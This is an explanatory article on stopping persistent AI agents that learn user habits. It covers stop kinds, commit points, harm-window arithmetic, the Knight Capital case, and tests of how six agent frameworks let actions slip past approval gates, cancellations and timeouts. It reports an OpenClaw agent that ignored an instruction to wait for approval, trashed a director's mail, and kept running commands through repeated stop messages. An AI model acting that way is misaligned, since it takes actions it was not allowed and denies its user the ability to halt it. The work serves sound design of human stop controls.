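# Stopping persistent AI agents that learn user habits: hard stops, pauses and cooldowns

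## How a persistent agent runs, and the ways of halting it

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps working or waiting in the background and can start tasks without a new request from its user. Unlike a chatbot, which answers when someone types, it may start on a schedule or when an e-mail arrives, even if its user isn't watching. Google's Gemini Spark works this way, and so does OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. These agents also keep and reuse notes about their users, so what they do depends partly on what the user did before.

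Halting a persistent agent is harder than closing a chat window, mostly because the agent has several parts: a language model, a program around the model, a schedule, a store of memories and a set of account permissions. Stopping one part can leave the others unchanged.

One example of a persistent agent is one that tidies an inbox. Every morning at 7:00 it goes through the new mail, archives newsletters, unsubscribes from mailing lists and sometimes sends a short reply. It also records what its user archives by hand, and archives similar messages the next day. This is an ordinary use of an agent, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists decluttering an inbox first among its examples.

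### One morning's run

A language model only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including running the model's loop, storing its memory and carrying out its tool calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions that builders of this software face. It treats the model as untrusted, so the model's reply is a request that the harness may or may not carry out.

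At 7:00 a trigger starts a run. A trigger is a time, message or event that starts the agent, and a run is one continuous execution from trigger to finish. The model plays no part in starting the run. For instance, OpenClaw's scheduler runs in the gateway, the agent's always-on background process, and "not inside the model", according to *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*.

Next the harness assembles the text the model will read: the user's instructions, a description of the available tools, the new messages, and whatever the agent has stored about the user. freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* stresses that the model has no other access to the user's history. For the inbox agent, this text might include 43 subject lines and a stored note that the user archives the bank's circulars unread.

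The harness sends all this to the model and gets a reply. The reply may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to read or change something outside the model, such as "archive messages 12, 15 and 31". The mailbox has not changed yet. The harness first checks the call against its permissions. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how a developer can approve certain tools in advance for the company's Claude agents, block others, or require a person's approval. If the call passes, the harness contacts the mail service with the user's credentials, and the mail service moves the messages. The harness then adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for another reply. This loop can repeat dozens of times in a long task.

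The run normally ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined what determines whether the loop continues in 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them the signal comes from the model's own output, in three it comes from the surrounding software (the harness), and the evidence on the last was incomplete. The survey chose its frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, so 13 in 17 is not an estimate for the whole market. Outer limits exist but can be loose. Anthropic's kit sets no default cap on rounds or spending, and OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives a default limit of 48 hours, after which the software aborts a run. Typing "please stop" only adds text for the model to read, so a halt that a user can count on has to act on the harness.

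### What runs where

With a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, the harness runs on the user's computer. The model usually runs in the cloud, so the harness sends the assembled text to a model provider and waits for the reply. The mailbox is on the mail company's servers. If the user switches the computer off, the tool calls stop because nothing is left to carry them out. The model provider may go on computing one last reply, but the harness won't receive it.

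Other agents run partly or wholly on their maker's machines. Gemini Spark can use the Chrome browser on the user's device or a separate browser on a remote computer. Google notes that a task in the remote browser can continue after the user closes the device. A task may also move to the remote browser if the device becomes unavailable partway through. Closing a laptop can therefore stop one agent completely and have no effect on another that looks the same on screen.

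The agent also has learned state, which is everything it has stored about its user and reuses later, including memories, inferred habits, saved skills and standing permissions. In these products the memory is mostly text, and the model itself stays the same from one day to the next. OpenClaw keeps its memory as plain Markdown files in a folder on the user's disk, including an optional file of stable preferences that the harness loads at the start of each session. The automatic memory in Anthropic's coding agent likewise consists of notes on the user's preferences and corrections. The inbox agent's knowledge about bank circulars could be a single line in a file, and that line would remain after any halt that does not specifically deal with it.

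### Commit points and in-flight actions

A stop can prevent an action only before the commit point in the agent's cycle, the moment after which the agent's software can no longer take the action back by itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) gives the handover of an e-mail for delivery as a typical case. Until the handover puts the e-mail on someone else's server, the harness can drop it without anyone outside knowing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) draws the line in nearly the same place, where the tool call crosses the system boundary. It describes this as the last point at which software can block the action without compensation, meaning a second action that reverses the first.

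It is safer to count an archived newsletter as committed, even though the agent can move it back, and to treat the repair as separate work. Moving it back takes a new tool call, which can fail and which an agent under a hard stop cannot make. Tallam sorts actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable ones. Even a simple inbox agent takes all three kinds. It can restore a newsletter to the inbox, it can rejoin a mailing list but not recover the issues missed in between, and it cannot unsend a reply.

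An in-flight action is one that the harness has started but that has not yet reached its commit point. Suppose at 7:04 the harness has sent the mail service a request to archive forty newsletters, one after another, and the service has archived and committed twenty-five. A stop at this moment can affect at most the other fifteen, and only if the harness can withdraw the request.

If the harness stops in the middle of such a batch, it may be unable to determine afterwards how far the batch got. Joshi's remedy is to log every action with side effects before starting it. After a restart, the harness can mark the interrupted action's entry "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The entry doesn't show whether the action was completed, but it keeps the agent from sending the same reply twice because the first attempt left no trace.

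### Four kinds of halt

Product menus use "stop", "pause", "cancel" and "turn off" loosely, so the definitions need some care.

A hard stop blocks every further action within its scope until someone deliberately restarts the agent. According to Joshi, once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. Open approval requests also lapse, so a late tap on "Allow" does nothing. In software that restarts itself after a crash, a hard stop can turn into a pause if a crash marker survives it, because the next launch then resumes the work the person had halted. Joshi lists this corner case on the basis of reasoning or a stray observation, not a test.

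A pause keeps the task and its state so that work can resume where it left off. Tallam defines it formally. A pause takes the agent's current state σ, a condition φ and an optional time limit τ, and the agent continues from σ when φ becomes true or τ runs out. Two further kinds of halt fall out of this definition by filling in the terms differently:

- An approval gate is a pause before one particular action, where φ is a person's answer, accept or reject. (Tallam lists this separately, as "escalation", because the decision passes to someone with more authority.)
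- A cooldown is a pause that ends by itself after a set time. There is no φ at all, only τ.

Tallam's pause may have both a condition and a time limit, so a button marked "Pause" does not tell the user which will end the halt. If the limit is an hour and the user returns after two, the agent will have worked for an hour without anyone deciding that it should. Approval gates have the same problem, because a request can expire unanswered. The harness may then treat silence as a refusal and never take the action, or treat it as consent, which makes the gate a cooldown that only delays the action.

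Approval gates are harder to use in background work because there may be nobody to ask. Joshi distinguishes watched runs, where a person is present to answer questions, from unwatched ones, and argues that an unwatched run should immediately refuse anything that would need approval. Otherwise the request waits. Joshi observed approval requests in five other harnesses, and four of those harnesses waited without a limit. An inbox agent that runs at 7:00 could draft a reply on Wednesday that is still waiting on Friday, when a quick "yes" from the user would send it even though it is stale.

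The table sets out the four as they should behave.

| Kind of halt | What it blocks | In-flight actions | What ends it | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Every further action within its scope | The harness cancels what it can; whatever commits anyway stands | A person deliberately restarts the agent | Committed effects, logs and learned state; also the schedule and account access, unless the stop covers them |
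| Pause | Every further action of the paused task | They finish or wait, and the task keeps their results | A person, or a condition set in advance | All of the above, plus the task and its place in the work |
| Approval gate | One action, and any other action in the run that needs approval | The action in question has not begun; others may finish | A person accepts or rejects | The run, which continues after either answer |
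| Cooldown | The same as a pause | The same as a pause | The clock | The same as a pause, including whatever caused the trouble |

Real software does not always match these rows. Khan listed four guarantees that people expect from such controls: nothing that needs approval happens while the request is open, a rejected action never happens, a resumed task performs each action at most once, and no further effects occur after a cancellation or a timeout. None of the six widely used open-source frameworks Khan tested met all four.

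Trade usage differs a little from these definitions. In the trade publication TechTarget, a hard stop also cuts network connections and revokes keys, and it always applies to the whole agent. This treats how firm a halt is and how much it covers as one thing, but a user may well want a hard stop for only one schedule. TechTarget also uses the term "circuit breakers" for triggers that halt an agent automatically when, for example, spending passes a limit. The resulting halt could be any of the four types.

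### What a stop covers

The scope of a stop can be one action, one run, one schedule, the whole agent, or the agent's access to accounts. Suppose the user looks at the phone at 7:04 on Wednesday and sees that the agent has just archived a bank letter that needed an answer.

The narrowest response is to refuse a single action. If an approval gate comes up for the next bank letter, the user can reject the action, and the letter stays where it is while the run continues. The harness passes the rejection to the model as the result of its tool call. According to Anthropic, Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. For example, it might label the letter "low priority", an action the user has not rejected.

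Ending the run is broader and should stop every remaining tool call of that morning and any helper agents the run has started. People can easily think a run has ended when it has not. OpenClaw has a command that waits for a run to finish and times out after 30 seconds by default, but the documentation states that the timeout does not stop the run, so the archiving may continue.

Even if the user properly ends Wednesday's run at 7:04, the agent starts again at 7:00 on Thursday, 23 hours and 56 minutes later. The schedule is stored separately from the run, so ending the run does not change it. Restarting the program would not have helped either. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains that the software saves its job definitions to disk so that they survive restarts, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, part of the manual for an agent called Hermes, likewise describes that agent's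 scheduler as fully durable. This is useful to someone who wants a reliable assistant, but it also brings the problem back, because Thursday's run loads the same memory as Wednesday's, including the line about bank circulars.

Pausing or deleting the schedule prevents the 7:00 run but leaves other triggers in place. OpenClaw also accepts signals from outside services, and it has an opt-in feature that infers follow-ups from ordinary conversation and brings them up later. If the user mentioned on Monday that a colleague was still waiting for a reply, the agent may raise the subject again even though the user never scheduled it. Stopping the whole agent disables all of these triggers, but the control for this is usually different from the one that ends a task. Google, for example, documents separate steps for stopping a task in Spark, pausing a schedule and turning Spark off.

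Even then the credentials remain valid. Revoking the agent's access at the mail company does not depend on the harness working correctly, because the mail service itself refuses the calls. But the schedule still starts new runs, which fail on the mailbox and may carry on in a calendar or chat account that the agent can still access. Any mail filter the agent has already set up also keeps sorting messages, because it is now part of the mailbox and runs without the agent.

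### Stop categories from machine safety

Machine builders faced a version of this problem long before software agents existed. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* restates for its robot arms. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power. Category 2 also brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

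A category 0 stop removes power immediately, but the drive coasts before it stops. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* says the underlying safety function is meant to help prevent an unintended start-up and "not stop a motor". According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot may also leave its programmed path during this stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the robot stays on its path until it stands still. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 for shutdown in danger and limits category 2 to changes of operating mode.

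Much of this carries over to agents. Killing the harness process in the middle of a task resembles category 0, because no new action starts but nothing controls how the actions already under way end. In the counterpart of category 1, the harness accepts no new tool calls, brings the current one to a safe state, writes its log, and only then shuts down and gives up its access. A safe state is one in which a halted task can rest without causing further harm. Suppose the inbox agent has written to a colleague to cancel Thursday's call but has not yet sent the message proposing Friday. An abrupt halt leaves the colleague with only the cancellation, while a controlled halt sends the second message or tells the user that it is missing. A pause corresponds to category 2, since the agent stops acting but its memory, process and permissions stay live. The rule against using category 2 in danger suggests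 caution about pausing an agent that is doing damage.

A machine has one power supply, which an electrician can locate, but an agent depends on a model provider, a running process, a schedule and a set of credentials. Cutting off any one of these leaves the others in place. Unlike a machine without electricity, an agent whose process has been stopped may therefore start again the next morning if its schedule is still active.

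Standstill is also harder to confirm in an agent than in a robot arm, which visibly stops moving. An agent's effects continue in other people's systems, where a message still reaches its recipient and a mail filter keeps running, so a quiet agent is poor evidence that nothing more is happening. The categories also omit cooldowns, since they cover how motion ends but not stops that end automatically.

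Machines and learning agents differ most in how they restart. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* notes that after a category 0 stop the machine must be reset to its initial state. An agent that learns has no initial state to return to unless someone saved a copy of its memory from before the problem began.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) traces the phrase "kill switch" to industrial control, where the means of halting a process, such as emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls and reactor shutdown rods, are external to it. The paper uses the phrase for halting a single agent in the middle of a task, while TechTarget uses it for a company's control over its own agents. In policy debates, such as those over California's vetoed bill SB 1047, it can mean shutting down a whole model.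 Different parties hold these powers, and the effects differ. A user who stops an inbox agent leaves the model running for everyone else. Shutting down a model need not stop an agent that uses it, because a harness such as OpenClaw supports fallback models and can switch to the next one when the first becomes unavailable.

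## The window of harm between noticing a problem and stopping the agent

A user who stops an agent because of a mistake is always late. This lag consists of the detection delay, D, from the agent's first wrong action until someone notices it, and the window of harm, W, from then until the agent's last effect on the world.

W has four parts. The user decides to stop the agent and then has to reach a control that works. The command takes some time to arrive at the harness, and actions already in flight take some time to finish. So:

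W = deciding + reaching the control + delivery + completion of in-flight actions

If the agent makes harmful changes at a steady rate r, their number N is roughly:

N ≈ r × (D + W)

### Three worked cases

Suppose an agent deletes one wanted e-mail every second, and its user notices after 20 seconds. The user needs 5 seconds to decide, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the deletions already in progress take 2 seconds to finish. Reaching the control takes 60 seconds if the only working one is on a computer at the other end of the house, or 3 seconds if a button on the phone works. In a third case, the agent makes one mistake a minute for eight hours while its user sleeps. These figures are illustrative.

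| Case | Rate | D | W | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User runs to the machine | 1 per second | 20 s | 5 + 60 + 1 + 2 = 68 s | 88 |
| Phone control works | 1 per second | 20 s | 5 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 11 s | 31 |
| Overnight | 1 per minute | 8 hours | 11 to 68 s | 480, plus about one more |

The phone control prevents 57 e-mails, but not the first 20, which the agent sent before the user noticed the problem. In the overnight case it prevents less than one action, because the 57 seconds it saves are shorter than the gap between two mistakes. Earlier notice would help more there. An alert that woke the user after half an hour would cut the total from 480 to about 31. A cap on the number of actions per run would also work, even if nobody is awake. With a cap of 50, the agent makes at most 50 mistakes in that run, however long D lasts.

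Part of the appeal of these agents is that they work overnight. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* stresses that OpenClaw acts "all while you sleep".

The formula assumes a steady rate, but real agents often don't have one. A single command can move hundreds of messages, so the damage may come in jumps with long gaps between them. If a jump is large enough, the damage is done before anyone could react.

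Mistakes also tend to be hard to spot among correct actions, which lengthens D. Suppose the inbox agent occasionally misfiles a message, and its user checks one action in ten at random. On average, the agent will have made ten mistakes by the time the user finds one. This holds whether it errs once an hour or once a week, because a lower error rate lengthens D in proportion. To catch the agent after two mistakes on average, the user has to check a larger share of its actions.

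N also counts every action equally, whether or not the agent can undo it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. The agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts, and stopping it afterwards could not recall any of them. Where even one wrong message or payment would be too many, only a check before the action solves the problem, so shortening D and W isn't enough.

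### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had to run to a computer to stop an agent. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaging it from her phone. The agent had handled a small test inbox for weeks, well enough that she came to trust it.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of the director's accounts when she pointed it at her personal inbox as well. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete there, and added "don't action until I tell you to". She was asking for an approval gate, but she made the request in a chat message to the model, and no setting in the harness enforced it.

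The agent began to clear the inbox without showing her a plan. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog with a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent's commands and her messages between them. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Another comment was a note to keep looping until all the old mail was gone.

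At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and stopped the agent by killing all its processes there.

The timestamps give a rough estimate of W. They show whole minutes, so between two and four minutes passed from her first message to her last, not counting the run to the computer. This is two or three times the 68 seconds of the worked case, because she spent about a minute finding out what was happening, where the worked case allows 5 seconds for deciding, and then two minutes on a control that didn't work. Those two minutes count as "reaching the control", just as the time on the stairs does.

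Even with a perfect phone control, the first minute alone would have allowed considerable harm. If deciding takes 60 seconds, W becomes 60 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 66 seconds, and the agent in the example deletes 86 e-mails, nearly as many as when the user decides quickly and has to run. Users naturally ask an agent what it is doing, but it does less harm if they halt it before asking.

The size of the loss is less certain than the headlines suggest. The figure of "hundreds" of e-mails comes from the agent's later reply, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* prints in full. In that reply, the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" the e-mails. Archived messages stay in the account, and mail services commonly keep trashed ones for a while, so "wiped" may overstate the permanent damage. The press accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots,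 without an independent log. PC Gamer allowed for the possibility that none of it was real, partly because it found it odd that she had not tried "stop" on its own. However, her account is detailed and unflattering to herself (she called it a "rookie mistake"), and it closely fits a change OpenClaw's developers made within days.

### Two failures with two explanations

Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction to wait got lost in the process. In compaction, OpenClaw replaces the older part of a session with a summary when the session outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that the agent may have fallen back on what it had been doing with the test inbox.

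This is plausible, but it remains Yue's inference. It also explains why weeks of success on the test inbox were poor evidence, since a small inbox would never have filled the model's context and so never have tested what compaction did to the rule. When she later asked whether the agent remembered being told to wait for approval, the reply began "Yes, I remember." That reply proves little for or against her inference, because her question restated the rule and a model can generate that answer from the question alone.

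Compaction does not explain why the stop messages failed. Yue sent them after the trouble had started, so summarizing older text should not have altered them. Other people pointed to her wording. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X saying that OpenClaw aborts its current task if the user sends only "stop", and that the user has to send it several times if several tasks are queued. Tom's Hardware also reports that readers told Yue a plain "stop" is hard-coded. Her screenshots show no message consisting of that word alone.

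The best evidence of how the harness handled Yue's messages is in OpenClaw's release notes. Version 2026.2.24 added several phrases that trigger an abort, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and the exact phrase "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The Openclaw Newsletter listed this release in the same issue as the story about Yue's inbox. Two of her four messages thus became stop commands shortly after she had sent them in vain, which strongly suggests that the harness had not recognised them and had treated them as ordinary conversation. Matching is still strict, so a stop phrase must be the whole message. Even a recognised stop may not take effect before the agent's next action.

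Some of the advice Yue received would have addressed only the first failure. Readers told her to put the rule in MEMORY.md, the agent's memory file, because its contents survive compaction, and the agent replied that it had now done so. This makes the rule more likely to be in the model's context, but it doesn't make the harness any more likely to block a deletion, and it would not have made her phone messages work any better.

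### How often people notice and step in

Yue was watching when the deletions began, so her D was probably short. No study of agents measures D directly. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's 2026 study of how people use its agents, which reports how often users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approval and how often they interrupt it.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, and a user can switch this off. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, gives these rates. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions or more, the share is above 40%. Interruptions rise as well, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. (A turn here is one stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

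The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the second pair of numbers as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They intervene nearly twice as often, but from a low base, so either description is fair. The two trends are also compatible. A user who approves every action can reject a bad one before it runs and has less need to interrupt. Once actions run without approval, interrupting is the only way left to object, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if users' attention had not changed.

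These figures don't measure the share of mistakes that people catch. An interruption may mean that the user spotted an error or just had something to add. If experienced users leave nine turns in ten alone, the agent may have been doing well, or the users may not have been watching. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from newcomers in skill and in the tasks they set. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted in The Greek Courier, includes a related caution from Anthropic that part of the shift towards automatic approval may reflect users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

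The median turn in the study lasted 45 seconds. In the worked case, the user who runs to the machine stops the agent 88 seconds after the first mistake, by which time a median turn would have ended on its own. The user with the phone control stops it after 31 seconds, in time to interrupt the last part of such a turn. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. These figures all come from interactive work, which someone started and presumably meant to look at. They are weak evidence about an inbox agent that starts by itself at 7:00, which users could well interrupt less often.

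### What drivers can teach about reaction time

Automated driving has far better data on how fast people step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. In each, a car drove itself until an alert sounded or a hazard appeared, and the researchers timed how long the driver took to brake, steer or press a button. The average across all conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest mean came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people take longer to respond when they have more time.

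Some of the differences between conditions bear on agents:

- Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average in direct comparisons.
- Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.
- A sound or vibration was 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual alert, though this rests on five or fewer comparisons for each.

In the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between the studies, the effects of the phone and the sound are each closer to half a second. An alert of any kind saved 0.58 seconds compared with none. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also attributes a reduction to alerts, but a much larger one of 64.7%.

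Little more than the direction of these results carries over to agents. The experiments start timing when the alert or hazard appears, so they leave out the time when something is wrong but nothing signals it, which is most of D in the overnight case. The driver is also within reach of the wheel and already knows what the brake does, whereas Yue had to work out what the agent was doing from a scrolling list of commands and then find a control that worked. A phone slows a driver down because the driver has to put it away, but for an agent's user the phone may be the control.

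Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating their averages as a safety margin. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and the averages exclude drivers who never reacted. Accidents come from the slowest reactions, which an average hides, and a fast reaction can still be a bad one. The finding about practice is probably the most useful for someone with an agent at home. A user who has stopped the agent once as a drill will at least know whether the phone control works.

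### Automatic detection

Automated monitoring is the obvious remedy for a long D because it can continue when the user cannot watch the agent. How much it helps depends on what the detector counts and how often it runs.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, documentation updated in June 2026, describes a detector for business agents that a trigger starts when a record, such as a support ticket, meets some condition. A badly written condition can start the agent on the same ticket again and again, and the customer pays for each run. The software logs every start, and a daily job checks the log for triggers that have fired at least five times within 24 hours on each of at least 25 records. After one day of this it sends a warning e-mail, and after two days in a row a stronger one. After three days in a row it sends a final warning and, in "enforce" mode, disables the trigger.

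Despite its name, the kill switch only e-mails warnings by default. It stops the agent only if the customer has turned on enforce mode.

With enforcement on and the other defaults unchanged, a faulty trigger runs for about three days before the software disables it, starting the agent at least 5 × 25 × 3 = 375 times. Customers can change the thresholds and shorten the look-back, but as long as the job runs once a day, a fault that begins just after one check goes undetected for nearly 24 hours. Manually re-enabling the trigger resets the count, so if the fault is still there, the trigger runs for another three days.

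Slow detection is defensible here because the harm is a bill that grows slowly, and a detector that reacted within a minute would also disable triggers that were merely busy. The same conflict arises with an agent that tidies an inbox. It might archive forty newsletters in a minute on a normal morning, so an alarm set at thirty a minute would go off every day until the user turned it off.

The detector would not have helped Yue, because it counts how often an agent starts and her agent did its damage within a single session. To limit such damage, a detector would have to count deletions during the run, compare them with what the user had approved, and halt the run without waiting for a reply to an e-mail.

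### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of a long window of harm involves trading software without AI. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it could not stop its own order-routing software for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

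The router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It also had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending smaller orders for customer orders that had already been filled.

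The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Knight had a chance to act before any of this. An internal system began e-mailing a group of staff at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 messages naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they came in, and Knight did not act on them. ServiceNow's default of warning by e-mail also depends on people reading the messages when they arrive.

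Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from. The monitoring tool did not show limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when volumes were high. Nearly all of the 45 minutes falls within W, and most of that time was spent deciding. The staff were at their desks and knew that something was wrong, but the firm had no procedure for halting the router, so they tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out.

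In one attempted repair, the staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because the flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. It raised r partway through W, a change that the formula's simple product leaves out. Trying to correct an agent with new instructions while it is still running carries a similar risk.

An automatic limit could have blocked Knight's orders without anyone first diagnosing the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in question, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both long and short positions. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading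 groups. It had no such shutdown for the router and, according to the SEC, no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

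## Making a stop take effect before the next action

Once a user has reached a working control, the harness must block the next action. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether six open-source agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build harnesses, do this reliably. Khan left out hosted products because outsiders have no local program to instrument. The results therefore show how a stop can fail, but they are not evidence about Gemini Spark or OpenClaw, neither of which was tested.

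### Four requirements and four failures

Khan's four requirements are that actions needing approval wait for it, rejections are final, resumed tasks do not repeat actions, and no action takes effect after a confirmed cancellation or timeout.

The first requirement can fail because a model may put several tool calls in one reply and the harness may run them in parallel. Suppose one reply contains two calls, one to cancel a hotel booking and one to e-mail the other guests that the trip is off. The harness starts a branch for each. The hotel branch pauses to ask for approval. The e-mail branch doesn't ask, because the developer assumed that one pause would hold up the whole run, so it sends the message. When the user taps "Reject" a minute later, the booking is kept, but the guests have already read that the trip is off.

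Khan calls this a sibling leak. It also breaks the second requirement, since the user's "no" comes after the e-mail has been sent. Answering faster would not help, because the e-mail leaves in the same step that raises the request, before the harness returns control to anything that could pass on an answer.

Double execution happens because some frameworks resume a paused step by running it again from its first line. Suppose an agent e-mails a colleague an agenda and then, in the same step, asks the user to approve a calendar invitation. When the user approves, the framework restarts the step, and the colleague receives the agenda a second time.

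An action can also finish after the user cancels it. Suppose the harness runs a slow job, such as sending a message with a large attachment, in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs on its own. When the user presses "Cancel", the harness stops waiting for the thread and the screen shows "Cancelled", but the thread keeps running and sends the message three seconds later.

A tool call that times out can still complete, just as a cancelled one can. If the harness allows a tool 30 seconds and the mail service needs 40, the harness reports a failure at 30 seconds, but the service still sends the message at 40. This can do more damage than a late cancellation, because a user who reads "timed out" may well send the message again.

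### Results for six frameworks

Khan tested for these failures with probes, which are short scripts that take the model's place. Each probe always issues the same tool calls, so the outcome depends only on the framework. The actions just wrote harmless entries to a log. Khan ran every probe in at least three separate computing environments, and each probe's result was the same in all of them.

| Framework | Action runs beside an open approval request | Action runs twice on resume | Action lands after a cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
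|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but the timeout appears only after the action has finished |
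| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside. CrewAI collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pre-action barrier to test.

Developers can avoid some of these failures, as the "No" entries show. The three frameworks that avoid double execution save completed work and reuse it on resume. Cancellation depends on details the user cannot see. In Python, the framework can interrupt a tool written to hand back control at regular points, but not the same tool running on a separate thread. LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, cannot interrupt either kind.

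Khan then tested 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows to check whether the sibling leak was specific to the hand-written probes. Each workflow had three to eight tasks, including one approval gate and one to three actions. All 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch.

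The gate therefore holds back the actions placed behind it. The only work it fails to stop is work running alongside it in the step that raises the request. A developer could put every irreversible action behind its own gate, but the user would then have to answer more questions. LangGraph also does not yet handle this smoothly. Khan cites an open issue in which a task with two pending requests runs again after a single answer.

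An obvious remedy is a durable-execution engine, which records completed work so that it can recover from a crash without repeating that work. Khan tried Temporal, the most commonly suggested one. It prevented actions from running twice, even when Khan shut down the program doing the work and forced Temporal to replay the whole history. However, a neighbouring action still ran during the wait for approval, and an action still took effect after a timeout. Cancellation worked only for a tool that regularly sent Temporal a "heartbeat", the signal through which Temporal delivers the cancellation. Temporal's manual describes cancellation as cooperative, so these results don't contradict what its makers have promised.

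Joshi found the cancellation failure independently in Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness. Pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion". But the command kept running and finished its side effect, and the program exited with a success code about 30 seconds after the start. This happened in all three runs.

One late action adds little to a long series of mistakes. In the earlier example, the user with the phone control lost 31 e-mails, 2 of them to in-flight deletions. A late action matters much more when it is a payment.

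### How often real models trigger the sibling leak

A sibling leak can happen only when a model puts a consequential call and another call in the same reply. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each. GPT-4o did this in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, but the rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o did so in 75% of runs on a clean-up task and in none on a transfer task, where Claude did so in 34%.

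The other three models scored almost zero at first. Khan had reached them through a shared access service, where they never combined calls even when both were harmless, so the low scores were not evidence that the models were cautious. On more direct routes, Llama 3.3 70B scored 8%, a newer Gemini model 2% and a newer DeepSeek model zero.

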